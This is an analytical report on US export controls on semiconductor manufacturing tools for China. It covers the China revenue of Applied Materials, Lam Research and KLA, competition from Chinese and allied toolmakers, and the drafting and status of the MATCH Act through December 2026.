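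So far, the American firms seem to have lost only modest sales to foreign rivals that supply restricted companies. But a country-wide ban on 300-millimetre tools would put at risk much of the $20.6 billion that the American firms earned in China in fiscal 2024. The argument about research money is strongest against such a ban. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* also warns that lost China revenue could weaken the research on which American firms' lead depends.

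The committee answers that if China cannot build a fab, someone else will build one to make the same chips and will need the same tools. It quotes KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, who was asked whether the 2022 controls made him worry about investment in Chinese fabs. He replied that "frankly, it doesn't matter that much", since customers would invest somewhere else. But Wallace was talking about customers who might choose not to build in China. A Chinese state-owned chipmaker is unlikely to move its fab abroad, and KLA would lose the sale if Tokyo Electron equipped that fab instead.

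### Whether the controls drive China to replace American tools

Allen had answered the firms' third argument in November 2024, in the other of his two papers for CSIS, which RAND funded. China wanted to replace foreign tools long before Washington restricted them. A 2015 government roadmap set a target for Chinese firms to supply half of the process equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020. YMTC assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to remove American technology in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it.

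Both sides can draw on the YMTC example. Allen himself says that the company acted because it feared future controls, after Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE the year before. He accepts that the controls made China keener to replace American tools, but denies that they necessarily made it better at doing so, since they also took away American parts and expertise. *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, also from CSIS, argues instead that the controls did not change China's policy but "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. It is hard to tell which view is right because estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2023 range from 9.6% in Allen's paper to 40% in the paper by Reinsch and colleagues.

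Allen responds to the argument about research money by comparing chip tools to nuclear submarines. Selling submarines to China would also bring in revenue and might reduce demand for Chinese ones, Allen argues, but nobody thinks it would protect America's lead. China would copy the submarines and keep building its own. This is a sound argument against relying on sales to keep China dependent, but it does not answer the complaint about foreign rivals, because Tokyo Electron sells etching tools to China and no ally is offering to sell it nuclear submarines.

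Allen's stronger point is that half measures do nearly as much harm as strict controls and bring few of the benefits. Once Chinese buyers believe that American suppliers are unreliable, they will look for alternatives, however many kinds of tool Washington bans. By then, much of the harm to the United States is done, so it might as well tighten the controls and get more of the benefits. This argument assumes that the remaining sales are worth little, but in fiscal 2024 they made up 40% of the three firms' revenue.

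### Binding the allies or easing the rules

Both sides cite the evidence about foreign rivals. McGuire takes Tokyo Electron's sales as proof that the allies' controls are too weak. He would suspend the 33-country exemption and restore it for each government that fully matched the American rules, much as Washington did in building the coalition against Russia in 2022. The committee would try diplomacy first, with tariff reductions among the incentives, and use the product rule if that failed. It argues that toolmakers in all the allied countries should share the short-term pain.

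Reinsch and colleagues look at the same gap and conclude that Washington should limit further controls of its own. They also want the allies to do more, but expect that Washington will have to offer something in return. They suggest dropping the American rules that allies find hardest to justify, such as those on some memory chips and on 14- and 16-nanometre logic.

Both plans have a practical weakness. Reinsch and colleagues warned that foreign toolmakers would escape a wider product rule by removing American parts. The December 2024 test, which covers any tool containing a chip made with US technology, has since made that far harder. But allied governments had reportedly said they would not help enforce such a rule against their own companies, and BIS alone would struggle to police Tokyo Electron's shipments from Japan. Easing the rules, as Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge, might not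 win back the lost customers. A Chinese fab that has already switched to a Japanese supplier has little reason to return if the next administration could tighten the rules again.

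## 2025 and 2026: lower China shares, Chinese toolmakers and the MATCH Act

China supplied about 32% of the three firms' combined revenue in fiscal 2025, down from 40% the year before. The decline in dollars was much smaller.

| Firm | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $10.12bn (37%) | about $8.5bn (30%) |
| Lam Research | about $6.3bn (42%) | about $6.3bn (34%) |
| KLA | $4.20bn (43%) | about $4.0bn (33%) |
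| Together | $20.6bn (40%) | about $18.8bn (32%) |

The 2025 dollar amounts are each firm's China share multiplied by its total revenue, which was $28.37 billion at Applied Materials, about $18.4 billion at Lam and about $12.2 billion at KLA.

Sales to China fell by about 9%, while sales everywhere else rose by more than a quarter. If sales elsewhere had stayed at their 2024 level, China's share would still have been above 37%, so most of the drop in China's share came from higher sales elsewhere. At Lam, those higher sales explain the entire drop. Only Applied's sales to China fell by a large amount, about $1.6 billion.

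Applied credited its growth to AI, which was driving investment in advanced chips. Growth sped up in 2026, and Applied Materials (2026) reported record revenue of $9.12 billion for the quarter to July, 25% more than a year earlier. Sales to China would have had to grow by 25% too to keep their share of revenue.

### Lam's swings

China's share of Lam's revenue was 43% in the quarter to September 2025, 26% in the quarter to June 2026 and 35% in the quarter to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Although the share fell by eight points between the two September quarters, Lam's sales in China grew by about a quarter, from $2.3 billion to $2.89 billion, because its total revenue rose from about $5.3 billion to a record $8.22 billion.

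Lam's China revenue did dip in June 2026, however. September's revenue of $8.22 billion was a record, so June's total must have been lower, and China's 26% share of it less than $2.14 billion. Lam's China revenue then rose by at least 35% the next quarter.

Lam's sales to China were flat in fiscal 2025, and by September 2026 its quarterly sales there were more than 80% above the quarterly average for fiscal 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese fabs did most of their buying early, in 2023 and 2024, which should have led to a slump.

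A weaker version of the view may still be true, that Chinese buyers speed up their orders whenever new rules seem likely. The September 2025 quarter ended just as BIS tightened the Entity List, and the rebound a year later came while Congress was considering much wider controls. But a few large deliveries to memory makers could produce the same pattern, and two peaks are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

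### What the rules cost

Applied Materials blamed much of its decline on regulation. On its November 2025 earnings call, it told investors that several trade-rule changes over the previous 12 months, a period that included the December 2024 controls, had shrunk the Chinese market open to it. But Lam and KLA faced the same controls, and their China sales fell little or not at all in dollars. Applied's 2024 figure also included the unusually large DRAM shipments, so part of its decline was probably due to the end of those shipments.

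The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by those on the list. It came too late to explain much of the drop in China's share of the toolmakers' sales, and BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping.

While the rule was in force, it blocked $110 million of Applied's shipments, according to Parameter's *Applied Materials AMAT Stock Slides on China Demand Warning*. China supplied 29% of the company's revenue in that quarter, and the blocked shipments would have raised this to about 30%. Lam's and KLA's 2025 fiscal years ended in June, three months before the rule existed.

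Parameter also gives a forecast of $600 million in lost revenue in fiscal 2026 from expanded restrictions, about 7% of Applied's China revenue in fiscal 2025. If the forecast was mainly about the affiliates rule, the suspension should have spared Applied most of that loss.

Lam states in its filing that licensing requirements have reduced its China revenue and may reduce it further. This is compatible with record sales, since Lam might have sold even more without the rules, but the filing's general warning is little help in estimating how much more.

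### Chinese toolmakers

Lam also warns investors that the licensing rules expose it to more foreign competition, though EconoTimes notes that the filing names no competitors. Lam's foreign competitors include NAURA and AMEC, two of the largest Chinese toolmakers, which sell etching and deposition tools that compete directly with Lam's and Applied's.

Chinese authorities now require companies building new fabs to buy half their tools from domestic suppliers. That is more than the highest estimate of those suppliers' share of the home market in 2023. The American firms share the other half with ASML and Tokyo Electron. Lithography machines are expensive and Chinese fabs can hardly replace ASML's, so the requirement should reduce foreign sales of etching, deposition and cleaning tools the most.

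The requirement has not yet stopped Lam's sales from growing. Perhaps China is building so many fabs that Lam can lose market share and still sell more, or perhaps many of the fabs now buying tools made their plans before the requirement took hold. The American firms' revenue alone is not enough to judge between these explanations. That would take figures for how much Chinese fabs spend on each type of tool from each supplier.

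Press reports in July 2026 described a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine. That would be an important step, but a fab needs many machines that run accurately day and night. One working machine would not show that a Chinese company can supply them.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Supporters of wider controls turned to Congress in 2026. On 2 April Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the MATCH Act with ten co-sponsors from both parties. They included John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out four steps:

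1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, US officials list the tools and fabs it covers.
2. They ask allied governments to stop sales of those tools to all of China, and to stop companies from supplying or servicing the listed fabs.
3. By day 150, they extend US country-wide controls to every American-made tool on the list. They also either certify to Congress that all the allied supplier countries have matched the controls or name those that have not.
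4. For each country named, Washington imposes the controls itself on tools and parts shipped from there.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an allied government was already taking concrete steps. They could lift any controls they had imposed once that government had adopted comparable ones. The act would expire after five years.

In the fourth step, the United States could claim authority over the foreign tools directly or restrict the American components they need. The bill would cover foreign goods with any controlled American content, instead of applying the usual 25% threshold. Asian-made parts like those that BIS treated as outside US rules in its case against Applied could then be covered if they contained a single controlled American component. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a foreign company that ignored the controls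 could in theory face fines, lose access to American technology and even have its assets seized.

A tool is covered if no Chinese company makes a comparable one in large numbers. The April bill also names some tools, including all immersion lithography machines and all cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. By default, it also covers the node-agnostic tools that BIS has restricted for certain buyers since December 2024, unless officials decide otherwise. This default is the most expensive part of the bill for Applied, Lam and KLA because it could end sales of ordinary etching, deposition and inspection tools to all Chinese-owned fabs.

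Covered fabs are those that make advanced chips, plus any fab connected with SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong (another large contract chipmaker) or a Chinese toolmaker. SMIC's older lines would therefore lose their case-by-case review.

The act exempts foreign-owned and foreign-operated fabs in China that existed when it became law. SK Hynix could therefore keep equipping its existing DRAM fab there, but a new fab would not qualify. The exemption also protects some of the American firms' China revenue.

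### How the bill changed

Baumgartner soon offered a softer text, dated 20 April. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives allies more time and drops the instruction to refuse servicing licences. In June, his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill. The last row of the table is based on Faisal's (2026) account of the defence bill negotiations, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

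| Version | Time for allies | Possible extension | Servicing at covered fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | Licence needed, policy of denial |
| House substitute, 20 April | 240 days | 60 days | Licence needed, no denial policy set |
| June amendment | 240 days | 60 days | Same as the substitute |
| Defence bill, as reported in December | 150 days | not reported | US permission needed, no outright ban |

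A Senate bill, S. 4281, had the same policy of denial for servicing as the first House bill. The reported compromise thus combines the April bill's shorter deadline with the House substitute's looser servicing clause.

All three House texts define servicing broadly enough to include remote help with a production problem. The substitute and the June amendment require officials to certify that US and allied servicing licences "are reviewed under the same standard". This probably means that Washington and its allies must treat applications alike, which would leave them free to approve many. But the sentence before this requirement sets a presumption of denial for exports, and a strict official might read "the same standard" as extending that presumption to servicing.

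The substitute also adopts McGuire's suggestions that BIS use the existing ban on servicing illegally exported goods and remove allied countries' current exemption from US rules.

The change to the list of tools mattered more to the American toolmakers. The substitute drops the presumption that node-agnostic tools are covered. Of those tools, it guarantees only a lithography entry, and it widens that entry by removing one of the technical limits, probably to cover all immersion machines. Officials could still add etching, deposition or inspection tools after a review, but the minimum list now covers mostly ASML's products and tools that BIS already controls for the whole of China.

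The June amendment may narrow the list further. The earlier texts compare Chinese tools with those of the world market leader, while the June text compares them with tools sold by the United States and its allies in general. A Chinese etching tool could be much worse than Lam's best model and still match one on sale in Japan. Officials could also keep their findings about the allies confidential, so the public might not learn which governments had failed to match the controls.

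### The case for the bill, and against it

The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), written in support of the bill, argues that China gets tools from the Netherlands and Japan that American firms may not sell it. It points to the hundreds of ASML immersion machines that China has imported, which need constant servicing. The gap between American and allied controls is real, but the primer exaggerates when it describes American toolmakers as restricted from selling directly to China, where they earned almost $19 billion in fiscal 2025.

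FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill the day it was introduced, argues that the bill could make Huawei's existing lithography machines obsolete within a few years by ending servicing and restricting new sales.

That forecast depended on a clause that negotiators have since weakened. If ASML needs only a licence, the effect on Huawei will depend on how often US officials grant one. Before 2025, BIS approved most of the SMIC licence applications it ruled on from two toolmakers, but those were probably for older equipment, and it may be much stricter about an advanced fab. Still, a licence requirement without a policy of denial is much less certain to shut down machines than the version FDD Action endorsed.

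Allied consent is the biggest practical problem. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* warned in October that ASML risked being squeezed between the two countries. It puts the ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML would lose less if Washington granted many servicing licences, but the Dutch government would still have to accept American control over Dutch engineers' work on Dutch machines in China, or adopt the controls itself under threat.

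China could also retaliate. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government denounced the measures in July. Because the bill targets CXMT and YMTC as well as SMIC, it would hold back new supplies of memory chips, which are already scarce. Buyers of phones and computers outside China would then bear some of the cost.

The three American toolmakers have reasons to want some parts of the bill and fear others. Matching controls would address their complaint about Tokyo Electron. Two clauses in the House substitute seem designed to benefit them. One states that nothing in the act directs officials to subject American firms to controls that allies do not match in practice. The other forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

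But controls that treat all foreign suppliers equally still leave the three firms with fewer customers in China, and only Chinese suppliers would stand to gain. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a newsletter item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported significant opposition in the tech industry to the MATCH Act and two related chip bills, with different companies lobbying on each. The length of the tool list probably matters more to Applied, Lam and KLA than anything else in the final text.

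### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill, and by mid-July senators planned to include it in a package of amendments to their defence bill. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text for both chambers.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill. Leaders expected to publish it within days.

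The MATCH Act was therefore close to passing in early December, but both chambers still had to vote on the final text and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to that bill is a good way to get it passed, but leaders can remove the measure before the vote. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to have an AI chip measure removed from that year's bill.

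If the president signs the act by the end of December with the 150-day deadline intact, allied governments will have until late May 2027 at the latest to meet it, unless Washington grants an extension. Chinese fabs will have the same period to buy whatever remains legal. If Lam's sales to them continue at the rate of the September 2026 quarter, Lam alone would sell them about $4.8 billion of tools and services over those five months.
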